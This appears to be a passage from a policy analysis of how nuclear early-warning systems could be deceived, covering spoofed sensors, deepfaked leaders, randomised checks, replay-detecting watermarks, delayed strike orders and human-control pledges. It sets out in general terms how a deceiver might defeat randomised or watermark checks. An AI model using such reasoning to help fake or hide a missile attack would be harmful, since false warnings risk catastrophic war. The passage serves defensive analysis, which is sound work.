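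Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. Kütt said most participants chose to escalate and hardly any held back, according to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a copy of a Guardian report. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. The researchers concluded that a real president might not make the rational assessment that American nuclear policy assumes.

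This is the most troubling evidence against relying on the leader as the last safeguard. The participants felt uncertain, but most did not wait. However, they were not presidents, and they knew that no one would die. The simulation's three options for retaliating may also have made retaliation seem like the expected answer. Weiner and Kütt (2025) published transcripts of the sessions and interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can examine how often participants questioned the warning itself.

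### Deepfakes aimed at leaders

A deceiver could also try to influence a leader's expectations without interfering with the sensors. In 2025, Dumbacher discussed deepfakes in connection with nuclear war. Deepfakes are realistic fake videos, images or voices made with AI. Some early political examples targeted the public. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, and in June 2023, several Russian stations broadcast a fake address in which President Putin declared martial law.

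Impostors have since approached officials directly. In September 2024, someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister held a video call with Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee. Cardin became suspicious because the questions were out of character, and he ended the call. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

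Cardin's response is good evidence that context helps people detect an impostor, because he judged the caller partly by what the real man would have asked. But he could hang up without consequences. A president who receives an apparent call from an ally during a missile warning would have less time to consider whether the caller sounded right, and more reason to fear ignoring the call.

A deepfake would probably be most useful before a false warning, to make leaders expect an attack. According to Ben-Zvi, officials respond when their beliefs and the specific signs agree. A fake video or call could create the belief, and false sensor reports could supply the signs. In later work on how network structure affects the risk of nuclear use, Schneider (2026) treats cyberattacks that exploit trust as a separate danger from the vulnerability of central nodes.

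A fixed rule that considers only infrared and radar reports has a clear advantage over people because a fake telephone call can't affect it. Each additional kind of context that people use gives someone another way to mislead them.

### Rule and person compared

The four aims an adversary might have put different demands on a rule and on a person.

| Adversary's aim | A fixed two-sensor rule | A person |
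|---|---|---|
| Provoke a launch | Rejects a fake that reaches one sensor, but accepts any fake that reaches both | May doubt a complete fake, but may believe an incomplete one in a crisis |
| Hide a real attack | Does not confirm the attack if one sensor is silent | May act on the other sensor's report, or may explain it away |
| Discredit the system | Does not change after false alarms | May lose trust, or switch the system off |
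| Draw off attention or interceptors | May confirm the attack without showing which objects matter | May suspect decoys, but has little time to sort them |

A person who can only reject what the rule has confirmed makes a provoked launch less likely, even if that person is often wrong. But a person who can also act before the rule is satisfied gives the deceiver another way to provoke one. According to Cammarota, NORAD's practice in 1985 made it possible for someone to act that early.

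People could do better than a fixed rule against an attacker who hides a strike. They might be suspicious when one sensor goes silent, especially if it fails just as the other reports a launch. But the record of surprise attacks suggests that people often explain such signs away. The rule has the advantage against an adversary who tries to discredit the system, because earlier alarms don't change how it responds. This advantage may be small in practice, since people decide whether to keep using the rule.

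A common hypothesis is that human doubt protects against false alarms but makes it easier to hide a real attack. The cases of Petrov and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 support the first half, and Pearl Harbor, Brest and Whaley's battles support the second. The hypothesis is fairly convincing for peacetime, but the Vincennes does not fit it. The crew had been fighting Iranian boats that day, and expecting an attack led them to disregard correct data. The virtual-reality study also fits poorly, since most participants retaliated despite their doubts.

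A better version of the hypothesis is that people doubt whatever conflicts with their expectations. That usually means doubting a warning of attack in peacetime, but during a crisis it may mean doubting evidence that no attack is happening.

The earlier example of two agreeing sensors shows how much this might matter. Over 10 million ordinary days, the sensors agreed 15 times, nine of them during real attacks. Suppose an officer reviews each agreement, rejects 80 per cent of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the real ones. In the crisis version, attack and deception are both a hundred times as likely. Suppose the officer now expects an attack and rejects only 20 per cent of the false agreements and 2 per cent of the real ones. All four rejection rates are assumptions.

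| Situation | Chance that agreement means an attack | Chance after the officer also accepts it | Real attacks the officer wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 60% | 87% | 10% |
| Crisis | 64% | 69% | 2% |

On ordinary days, the officer makes a confirmed warning much more trustworthy, but raises the share of real attacks that go unconfirmed from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent. In the crisis, the officer misses few more attacks but also stops few deceptions. A deceiver who wants to provoke a launch would therefore do best to wait for a crisis, while one who wants to hide an attack would prefer an ordinary day.

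## Does unpredictability protect a warning system from a deceiver?

Unpredictability can protect a warning system if a fake has to pass checks that the deceiver cannot identify in time. It helps much less against someone who can try repeatedly than against someone who gets only one attempt. The source of the unpredictability also matters, because a secret rule, a randomised rule and a person's judgment can all be hard to predict, for different reasons.

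### Secrecy, randomness and discretion

A secret rule stays the same every day, so a spy who learned it could use it for years. A randomised rule changes by chance from one alarm to the next, so even someone who knows the whole design knows only the odds that a particular check will come up. Discretion means that an officer or a leader decides what to check and what to believe. That leaves no complete design to steal, but a patient observer can study the habits of the people deciding.

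In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can easily change it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Under this principle, designers can still keep a design secret, but they should assume that the enemy already has it.

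A corroboration rule, like any design that many people have to work with, is hard to keep secret and expensive to replace after a leak. Its conditions are written into software, training and procedures at several command posts. Military secrets do leak, as when Warsaw Pact spies learned of Canopy Wing, the American programme to disrupt Soviet command. The government might never discover the leak. If it did, and a new rule required new equipment, the change could take years, as NORAD's upgrades did around 1980.

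Secrecy is still useful, because an adversary who has to guess at thresholds may guess wrong. Kerckhoffs's principle is only an objection to relying on secrecy. Dual phenomenology already meets the principle in part, because its outline has been public for decades and it still stops a deceiver who can fool only one kind of sensor. But it has no secret equivalent to a key, so a deceiver who can fool both kinds of sensor and knows the thresholds has nothing left to guess.

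### Ten possible checks

Suppose a warning centre can run ten checks on a report, such as asking a radar crew to confirm a track. A deceiver can satisfy seven of them but always fails the other three. If the centre uses the same three checks every time, and the deceiver knows they are among the seven it can satisfy, the fake always passes.

Now suppose the centre draws three of the ten checks at random for each alarm. There are 120 possible draws, and 35 of them contain only checks that the deceiver can satisfy:

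7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 35/120 ≈ 29%

Running all ten checks stops this deceiver every time, but it also rejects many real attacks. If each check independently accepts a real attack 95 per cent of the time, a real attack passes three checks 86 per cent of the time and all ten only 60 per cent of the time.

| Checks drawn at random (all must pass) | Chance that the fake passes | Chance that a real attack passes |
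|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 29% | 86% |
| 5 | 8% | 77% |
| 7 | Under 1% | 70% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

If there is time to run all ten checks, a fixed and public rule can do better than every rule in this table. Suppose the centre confirms an attack when at least eight of the ten checks pass. The deceiver can satisfy only seven and always fails, while a real attack passes about 99 per cent of the time. The rules in the table do worse because they either ignore most of the checks or let a single failed check prevent confirmation.

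The eight-check rule is weak because its designers have to guess how capable the deceiver is. A deceiver who can satisfy eight checks beats it every time, whereas three random checks would still stop that deceiver slightly more than half the time. Choosing checks at random therefore guards against underestimating the deceiver, and it is most useful when there isn't time to run every check. Infrared and radar data arrive anyway, so a warning centre would gain little by ignoring some of them at random. Telephoning radar sites takes time, so it would make more sense to choose at random which sites to call.

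Engineers would also have to protect the random draw. If an intruder at a common node can read it before sending the false data, the rule is as predictable as a fixed one. Engineers would also have to test 120 combinations of checks instead of one.

### Lessons from random patrols

Police and coastguards already use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, to randomise their patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual model, in which a defender commits to the odds of guarding each target and the attacker studies those odds before choosing one. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who has watched the guards long enough to know how often they visit a place, but not whether they will be there at a particular hour.

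Los Angeles International Airport has used such a system since 2007 to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) also reports a field test of TRUSTS, a system that schedules fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. In that test, its schedules did significantly better than competing schedules that had been improved with real-time knowledge.

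The benefit of the best odds can depend on how the opponent breaks a tie. In one small game that Korzhyk and colleagues describe, the first player does best by committing to a 50–50 choice between two actions. With those odds, the opponent's two replies are equally good for the opponent, but one gives the first player an average of 2.5 points and the other only half a point. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games of this kind, if the best commitment is a random one, the opponent has an equally good reply that hurts the player who made the commitment.

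The usual remedy is to shift the odds slightly, so that the opponent clearly prefers the harmless reply. In the small game, choosing the first action 49 per cent of the time instead of 50 still earns 2.49 points. But an opponent who makes a small mistake, or accepts a small loss, can still choose the harmful reply. Bulinski and colleagues note that the problem disappears in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Nuclear warning is not zero-sum, because a false alarm that leads to war could destroy both sides.

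Guards also randomise their patrols because they can't be everywhere, whereas warning satellites watch the same missile fields all the time, so a warning system would need randomness for a different reason. To calculate the best odds for its random choices, a defender has to know whether the attacker wants to fake an attack or hide one, because odds that make faking harder may make hiding easier.

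The defender may not know how much the attacker has observed. Korzhyk and colleagues found that this often doesn't matter, because under certain conditions the best strategy against an attacker who has studied the defender's odds is also a good one against an attacker who hasn't. But this result failed in a relatively large number of their test games when the attacker could strike several targets at once. Deceiving several sensors differs from attacking several targets, but the problems are similar enough that the single-target result may not apply to sensors.

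### Random test signals

Randomness can also expose replayed data, like the old readings that Stuxnet showed to operators in Iran. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, an announcement from the University of California research institute CITRIS, the engineer Bruno Sinopoli compares such replays to burglars replaying old security video. Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands that control a machine. An operator could, for example, turn a heater slightly up or down at random and look for matching changes in temperature, which replayed readings would not show.

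*A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) describes one way to look for the match. The system calculates the response that the random signal alone should produce, multiplies it by the reported measurement, and adds up the products over time. If the readings are genuine, the total tends to be positive because they include that response. If the intruder made up the readings without knowing the random signal, positive and negative products cancel out on average, so the expected total is zero.

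This test can often distinguish a fault from an attack, which an ordinary alarm can't do. A faulty machine still responds to the random signal, whereas recorded data replayed by an attacker don't. But the signal also disturbs the machine, and a stronger signal disturbs it more. The detector also has to skip moments when the expected response is too small to measure, which delays the alarm.

Weerakkody and colleagues assume that the intruder can change every reading but can't see the commands. Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2017), in *On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks*, tested a version of Mo and Sinopoli's detector without assuming that the commands were hidden. In 200 simulations of an industrial process, the alarm was on for more than 90 per cent of a typical attack when the intruder replayed old data, but for about 20 per cent when the intruder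 listened to the commands and learned how the process responded to them. An alarm that is on a fifth of the time might still attract attention, but only if it is usually off when nothing is wrong.

Rubio-Hernan and colleagues then switched between several random signals. This improved detection of that intruder but was less effective against one who used a better method of modelling the process. They also proved that their detector can't catch an intruder who has modelled the process perfectly.

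A test signal also fails to catch false data that an intruder adds to genuine readings, because the genuine part still contains the response to the signal. The attack on power grids works this way. Weerakkody and colleagues suggest encrypting the readings so that the intruder can replace them but can't read and adjust them.

A warning system has no control over a missile, so any test signal has to go through the system's own equipment. A radar can vary what it transmits and reject echoes that don't match, but an infrared satellite can't do this because it only receives. Engineers could also insert simulated targets into the data at random to check that reports are getting through, but that would be dangerous because simulated data have set off false alarms before. A test signal for a live warning network should therefore look nothing like an attack. Test signals would be most useful against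 someone replaying a recording of an empty sky to hide a real attack.

### When an attacker can try again

Random checks become much weaker if the attacker can repeat the same fake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed this for image-classification models. If a randomised model has a probability p of classifying a particular fake correctly, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p^N, which approaches zero as N grows unless p is 1. A fixed model gives the same answer every time, so repeating the fake gains the attacker nothing.

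The same arithmetic applies to the ten checks. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds when the deceiver can still satisfy seven of them and repeats the same fake.

| Number of attempts | New random draw each time | One secret draw, never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 82% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 29% |

A secret fixed rule seems better here, but only while it stays secret. A deceiver who learned it would know in advance whether the fake would work and, if it wouldn't, could wait or improve it. If the system instead draws a new rule each time, the deceiver can never be sure the fake will work.

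Lucas and colleagues also made non-random versions of three published defences to test whether the randomness was useful. Two were about as strong as the originals. Randomness did seem to help the third defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. The random version classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly, against 67 per cent for the version that always used the same noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83 per cent, and three patterns were enough to match the original.

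Attackers can also look for a fake that works whichever checks are randomly chosen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that a vast number of random possibilities may not make a defence much harder to beat, because a fake that works against a moderate sample of them will often work against the rest. Against a warning system, an attacker would build a fake that passes nearly all the checks instead of guessing which ones will be used.

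Recent work also finds that attackers can get around randomness by repeating queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a way to mislead attackers who use a model's scores as a guide, but advises against the randomised version of its method. An attacker could repeat each query until two different answers appeared, which would take only about five times as many queries. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects a model from people trying to copy it, describes any defence that randomises each query as "invertible by repetition", because the attacker can average the noise away. ADS-C therefore always alters the answer to a given input in the same way, but this means that the same inputs always get wrong answers.

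Repeated queries can reveal hidden randomness, which limits how often it can be reused. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) studies this problem in compressed summaries of data. If each query is answered with a fresh random summary, the number of queries supported grows roughly in proportion to the number of summaries. Methods that limit how much each answer reveals can make it grow roughly with the square instead, so a summary ten times as large could handle about 100 times as many queries. These results concern computer algorithms, and a warning network may not follow the same formula.

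### How many tries would a deceiver get?

Lucas and colleagues assumed that trying again is cheap and carries little risk, and that one success is enough. For someone trying to provoke a launch, one success would be enough, but trying again would be neither cheap nor safe. A fake that used real rockets would be expensive and would leave recordings behind. After one failure the victim would investigate, and might change the checks or identify the culprit. Such a deceiver would probably get one or two attempts, and the table gives a 29 per cent chance of success with one attempt and 50 per cent with two. These odds might discourage a deceiver, but they are far too high for a government to rely on unpredictability when the result could be a nuclear war.

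Deceivers also need to learn how their target is reacting. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a collection of essays written for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) identified this feedback as a key element of successful deception. Someone outside a warning network would get little feedback, though a false alarm can produce visible reactions, such as the aircraft takeoffs in November 1979.

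An intruder inside the network could learn much more without attempting a deception, and could probably work out a secret fixed rule by watching the system handle thousands of routine events. A fresh random draw each time would be harder to predict, because knowing past draws doesn't help predict the next one.

Random checks protect least against someone trying to discredit the system, because even a rejected fake adds a false alarm. Such a deceiver could also keep each attempt small and make it look like a fault, and so might be able to try many times.

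### Are people usefully unpredictable?

A random draw works as a check because it has no connection to anything the adversary can observe or influence. Nobody can be sure what an officer will do, but human judgment isn't random in this way. It depends on training, expectations and recent events, all of which an adversary can study. Petrov's judgment in 1983, for instance, depended partly on what his superiors had told him to expect.

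Daniel and colleagues write that deceivers can exploit their opponents' "predictable limitations". Even after being warned about deception, for example, people tend to reason from familiar cases. So a deceiver may find it easier to predict which way most officers will err than what one officer will do on a particular night.

Differences between officers can also help a deceiver. Suppose half the shifts have a sceptical officer, who rejects 80 per cent of false confirmations but also 10 per cent of real ones. The other half have a trusting officer, who rejects 20 per cent of false ones and 2 per cent of real ones.

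| When the adversary acts | False confirmations rejected | Real attacks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At a random time | 50% | 6% |
| During a trusting officer's shift | 20% | 2% |
| During a sceptical officer's shift | 80% | 10% |

An adversary who knew the rota would fake an attack during a trusting officer's shift and launch a real one during a sceptical officer's. Assigning shifts at random and keeping the rota secret would remove this advantage, but it would not improve either officer's judgment.

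The best argument for discretion is that some people understand an enemy unusually well. In an essay collected by Daniel and colleagues, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin proposed that people with "acumen", meaning skill in empathy, should judge whether suspicious information forms a believable story. He expected them to detect deception better than statistical methods because he thought each strategic deception was unique. He may be right about such people, but a skilled deceiver also tries to tell a believable story. And if these people do better, they do so because of their insight, which would still help if the adversary knew exactly who they were.

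Unpredictable leaders are harder to trick into launching. Daniel and Herbig distinguish deceptions that make the target sure of something false from those that only add to its confusion. A deceiver who wants a launch has to make leaders sure of an attack, while one who wants to hide an attack may only need to confuse them.

### What a rival needs to predict

A rival's uncertainty about how a country will respond can help deter an attack, and Podvig thinks the wording of Russia's doctrine may be meant to create such uncertainty. Random checks might weaken deterrence a little, because the rule that draws three checks fails to confirm 14 per cent of real attacks. But few governments would start a nuclear war for a 14 per cent chance of avoiding confirmation, especially if the victim's submarines could still retaliate. The loss would matter more to a country that depended on warning because its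 weapons could not survive a first strike.

The harm to reassurance between rivals is probably greater. A country that tests missiles or launches satellites needs to know that its rival won't mistake a launch for an attack. If it cannot predict how the rival will interpret a launch, it may put its own forces on alert as a precaution, which could alarm the rival. A third party trying to start a war between them would benefit from this nervousness, even if the random checks were more likely to catch its fake.

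A government could reduce the problem by randomising only how it verifies a warning and disclosing how it will respond to the result. For example, it could announce that it will not fire in response to a single missile, but keep secret which radar sites its officers will call. Its rival would still have to take the announcement on trust, because the secrecy would hide the checks from the rival as well as from a deceiver.

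## What can be done when sensors agree but may have been deceived?

A remedy that works only if the adversary doesn't know about it may fail just when a government needs it. Separate processing and extra evidence still help against an informed deceiver, because they give the deceiver more to fake. Being able to wait helps more, because the deceiver then has to keep up the deception past when the missiles should have landed.

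### Keeping the evidence separate

Separate processing chains for infrared and radar data keep much of their value even if an adversary knows the layout, because knowing that a second chain exists does not provide access to it. They are also somewhat slower than fusion. Richter and Tom expect that officers under time pressure may rely on a high-confidence fused assessment instead of checking whether two distinct systems agree. Running separate assessments alongside a fused one would therefore achieve little unless officers had to look at the separate ones before reporting an attack. Organisations may resist anything that slows them down. Richter and Tom cite the director of a Chinese Rocket Force research office who won praise for eliminating security measures that had delayed command and control.

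An informed adversary would look for whatever the chains have in common. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend more varied systems, a wider range of suppliers, simpler designs, more component testing, and keeping some non-digital equipment. According to Hayes, two fixed American ground sites can process and release satellite data at the same time, but one is always the prime site and the other its backup. They could also check each other if they ran different software and someone compared their results.

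Staff can trace an alarm to its origin if the system records which sensor produced each report. The communications processor that Hayes describes already tracks and logs messages. An intruder who knows about the log will try to alter it, so a second copy has to be kept out of reach, such as at the sensor site. Staff could then identify a fake radar report at NORAD because the radar's own log would have no matching entry. Like the raw-data check, this would not catch false data inserted at the sensor. The comparison would also have to take seconds to be useful during the alarm and not only in a later investigation.

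People need access to this evidence as well. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine an American sergeant in 2028 who has always checked alarms against his sensor's raw output. After new machine-learning tools are introduced, he can no longer see the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. Governments can avoid this problem cheaply by requiring that new equipment let operators check the raw data.

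### Evidence that is hard to fake

A third sensor helps greatly, but only as long as the deceiver cannot control it. The best additional evidence is therefore hard to fake, even for someone who knows the victim will look for it. Random checks can help when there is no time to examine everything.

Intelligence about an enemy's preparations might help expose a deception. A country planning a large attack might move submarines or leaders beforehand, so an apparent massive strike with no sign of preparation would be suspicious. But a real attacker would try to hide its preparations, and a deceiver could wait for a crisis in which the enemy was already moving its forces.

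Nuclear explosions are much harder to fake. An intruder could insert a false report from detonation sensors, but a real explosion on a country's own territory would also shake seismographs, destroy communications and leave witnesses. Hayes adds that the American system has a dedicated path for reporting detonations, and that commanders must assess each one individually, regardless of what they concluded about earlier missiles or explosions.

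### Waiting for proof

Since 1979, the United States has kept the option of firing before such proof arrives. Falcone and colleagues call this launch under attack, but it is the same as launch on warning, because a president could use it before any warhead had landed. Planners in the 1970s feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos, so they wanted to be able to launch them within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 to detect the attack, assess it, contact the president and make the decision.

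Whether it makes sense to launch early depends on what waiting would cost. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the extra harm from waiting if it is real, and W the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. On average, launching at once is better only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × W

So L must be greater than (1 − p)/p times W.

| Chance that the attack is real | Launching at once is better only if waiting is at least this bad, compared with starting a war by mistake |
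|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% as bad |
| 90% | 11% as bad |
| 64% | 56% as bad |

The top and bottom rows come from the earlier crisis example. A leader who ignored possible deception might launch even if waiting would do little harm, while one who allowed for it would need a far stronger reason to launch. Nobody can really measure L and W, and the formula leaves out how a policy of waiting might affect deterrence. But it shows that a government can protect itself against deception by making L small, even if it can't make its sensors more trustworthy.

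Forces that can survive a first strike, such as submarines, make L small, as Schelling's argument implies. An adversary gains little from knowing about them, because a false warning can no longer create an urgent need to launch.

Critics reply that a country that waits may lose its land-based missiles, its leaders, or both. On the missiles, Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive. According to another analysis they cite, the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. These results depend on assumptions about how accurate and reliable Russian missiles are, but the submarines would remain even if the simulations are too optimistic.

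The danger to the leadership is harder to dismiss, because a submarine's missile could reach a capital within minutes. A country can prepare successors and several command posts, so an attacker cannot count on killing everyone who could order retaliation. This answer, like the one about submarines, is weaker for a country whose few weapons an enemy could find, or one with a single leader whom nobody can replace quickly.

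An informed third party with one nuclear weapon could also exploit waiting by combining a real explosion with a false missile warning. Leaders could guard against this by checking whether the number and location of explosions match the warning, since one explosion does not confirm an attack by 200 missiles. The deception would still require a nuclear weapon, which most of those who might want to start a war between other countries do not have.

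### An order the president can cancel

Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander, that addresses the danger to the president. Under "decide under attack", a president who receives a warning can order some or all of the nuclear forces to strike after a delay. The president cancels the order if the warning proves false, but the forces carry it out if the president dies or loses contact. The president could include submarines and land-based missiles but leave the bombers on the ground, to limit the risk of escalation if the warning is false.

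Winnefeld also belonged to the NTI study group that debated this option in its 2018 report. The group's example was a ten-hour delay, perhaps with the added condition that someone first confirm the attack and identify the attacker.

| The president's choice | If the attack is real | If the attack is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation with most of the force | A nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked |
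| Order a delayed strike | Retaliation with what survives, even if the president dies | No strike, if the cancellation reaches every unit |
| Give no order before warheads explode | Retaliation with what survives, if someone with authority survives | No strike |

Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could send a convincing false signal through several systems, wait for the president to give the order, and then disrupt communications so that nobody could cancel it. They answer that the delay would allow time to find another channel, and that alternative channels would still work because no warheads had landed.

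That seems a good answer for missile crews on land, but submarines are harder to reach, and the cancellation has to reach every unit. Suppose 20 units receive the order and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of missing the cancellation. The chance that at least one fires is then about 2 per cent. Good procedures could make the true figure much lower, and an adversary attacking the communications could make it higher.

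A safer version would let the order lapse unless a further message confirmed that warheads had exploded. Losing that message could weaken retaliation in a real attack, but it could not cause a launch in a fake one. But someone would need the authority to send the confirmation after the president's death, or a machine would have to send it.

Some members of the study group also objected that a president might order a strike too readily if the order was reversible. They thought an order carried out after the president's death would raise legal questions and rule out a response in proportion to the actual attack. They also worried that news of the order might leak and lead another country to attack first. A leak is especially serious if a third party is faking the attack to make the United States and Russia fight. The third party would no longer need to keep the deception going until a launch.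 It could be enough to provoke the delayed order and make sure Russia heard about it.

A delayed order is still far safer than an immediate launch on the same evidence. Unlike waiting, it allows retaliation even if everyone who could order it is lost, but it adds the risk that an attempt to cancel the order fails. This tradeoff seems worthwhile only for a government that doubts its successors would survive.

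### Agreements between rivals

If a third party faked the warning to set two governments against each other, both governments have reason to expose it. They can talk over a hotline, but a government that had launched missiles would deny it as firmly as one that had not, so a denial must be backed by facts the other side can check. The third party may also try to block the line or impersonate one of the speakers, so the two governments need a second channel and a way to verify who is calling.

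The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres that work around the clock. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, officials used them on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. The article proposes that China set up a similar centre.

Launch notification reduces the number of innocent launches that could cause alarm. The United States and Russia have agreed to notify each other of certain launches in advance, as have China and Russia. China has rejected calls for further agreements but voluntarily told the United States and other countries about its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Notices work only if they reach the warning crews, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch did not reach Russia's crews. Notices also can't stop deception, and where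 two countries reliably announce their launches, a fake launch may look more threatening because it wasn't announced.

Shared warning data would give each side evidence from sensors that a third party might not control. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow for exchanging such data, but it never began work. Its data would have been most useful if a third party had faked signs of an attack, because they could have reassured a country that its rival's missiles had not left their silos. They would have been much less useful if the rival was the deceiver, because it would also have supplied the data.

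Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer propose that states agree not to use cyber weapons against each other's nuclear systems. They accept that such norms would be difficult to verify and that the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems makes them harder to establish. They expect that states that had accepted the norm could more readily assume an intruder was a non-state actor and avoid escalating against each other. That assumption might defeat a third party trying to start a war, but it would also give a state that broke its promise an excuse. A pledge is probably most useful for reducing ordinary spying inside NC3, which a nervous government could mistake for preparation for an attack.

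Diplomacy on these measures has made little progress. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains no commitment on hotlines, launch notices or cyber intrusion. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that the leaders set no timeline. At the meeting, Xi called for open communication channels and ways to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

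Talks about AI may also help. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might be easier to reach than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a fund manager who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how one country could show that it had not attacked deliberately if AI agents entered the other's sensitive infrastructure. A false missile warning would raise the same question, and the two countries would have far less time to answer it.

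### Should governments share their warning procedures?

Hayes's proposal goes further than most. In July 2026 he called on nuclear-armed states to reveal their warning procedures and share them with their adversaries. He considers this the minimum first step towards meeting their duty under the laws of armed conflict to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. The American instruction uses many terms that nobody outside Strategic Command shares, so officials in different countries lack a common vocabulary for discussing an ambiguous launch. Hayes also argues that each country adjusts its system to its rivals' behaviour, and that American safety therefore depends partly on how those rivals understand American practice.

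A deceiver could learn from published rules what to fake. Hayes partly answers this concern by noting that many of the deletions in the released instruction cover information that is already public. For example, the text conceals the location of one satellite relay station, but independent researchers have identified the exact site and followed construction there in satellite photographs.

States have good reason to stop hiding what outsiders already know, but a building's location is much less useful to a deceiver than the threshold at which a system reports an attack. States could keep thresholds, software and the details of individual checks secret while still telling rivals what the main terms mean, who assesses a warning, and which events lead to an alert.

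The risk of publishing a launch rule also depends on the rule. If a country would launch whenever two sensors agreed, a deceiver would learn that faking two sensors was enough, whereas a rule of waiting for nuclear explosions would show that false sensor reports could not produce a launch. Governments with the safest procedures therefore risk the least by publishing them, although they might still fear that an attacker would exploit the wait. Publication also may not convince a rival, because it doesn't prove that the government follows the procedure.

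### Promises of human control

Governments have paid more attention to keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons than to the quality of the warnings those humans receive. Richter and Tom note that in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that a human should remain "in the loop" in decisions on nuclear use. This was a political statement and included no way to verify it.

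The following month, the annual American defence authorization act set a related national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy protects the steps after the decision, but a president could still base the decision on false data.

The American and Chinese accounts of their 2026 talks are vaguer about nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*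 (2026) reports Xi saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding covers more kinds of military decision than the 2024 statement, but being "involved" could mean as little as approving a machine's recommendation. The 2024 statement therefore remains the two countries' clearer public commitment on nuclear use.

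A human veto prevents a machine from launching weapons automatically on a false confirmation, and gives someone the chance to notice that the warning makes no sense. An adversary then has to deceive a person as well as the sensors, and cannot be sure how that person will respond.

But a veto doesn't give the person better evidence. If false data have reached every display, the person sees the same apparent attack that the machine detected. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

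Falcone and colleagues describe how such trust can build up without good reason. A warning system that correctly reports "no attack" every day for ten years will have been right more than 3,600 times, but that record doesn't show whether it can recognise a fake attack. Someone with 25 minutes to use a veto may still be reluctant to overrule the system.

A veto is also useless against an adversary who hides a real attack, because there is no launch recommendation to reject. The commitments of 2024 and 2026 set no standard for what the human must check or how long the decision may take, so a president who launched within minutes on data fabricated by an intruder would not have broken any of them.
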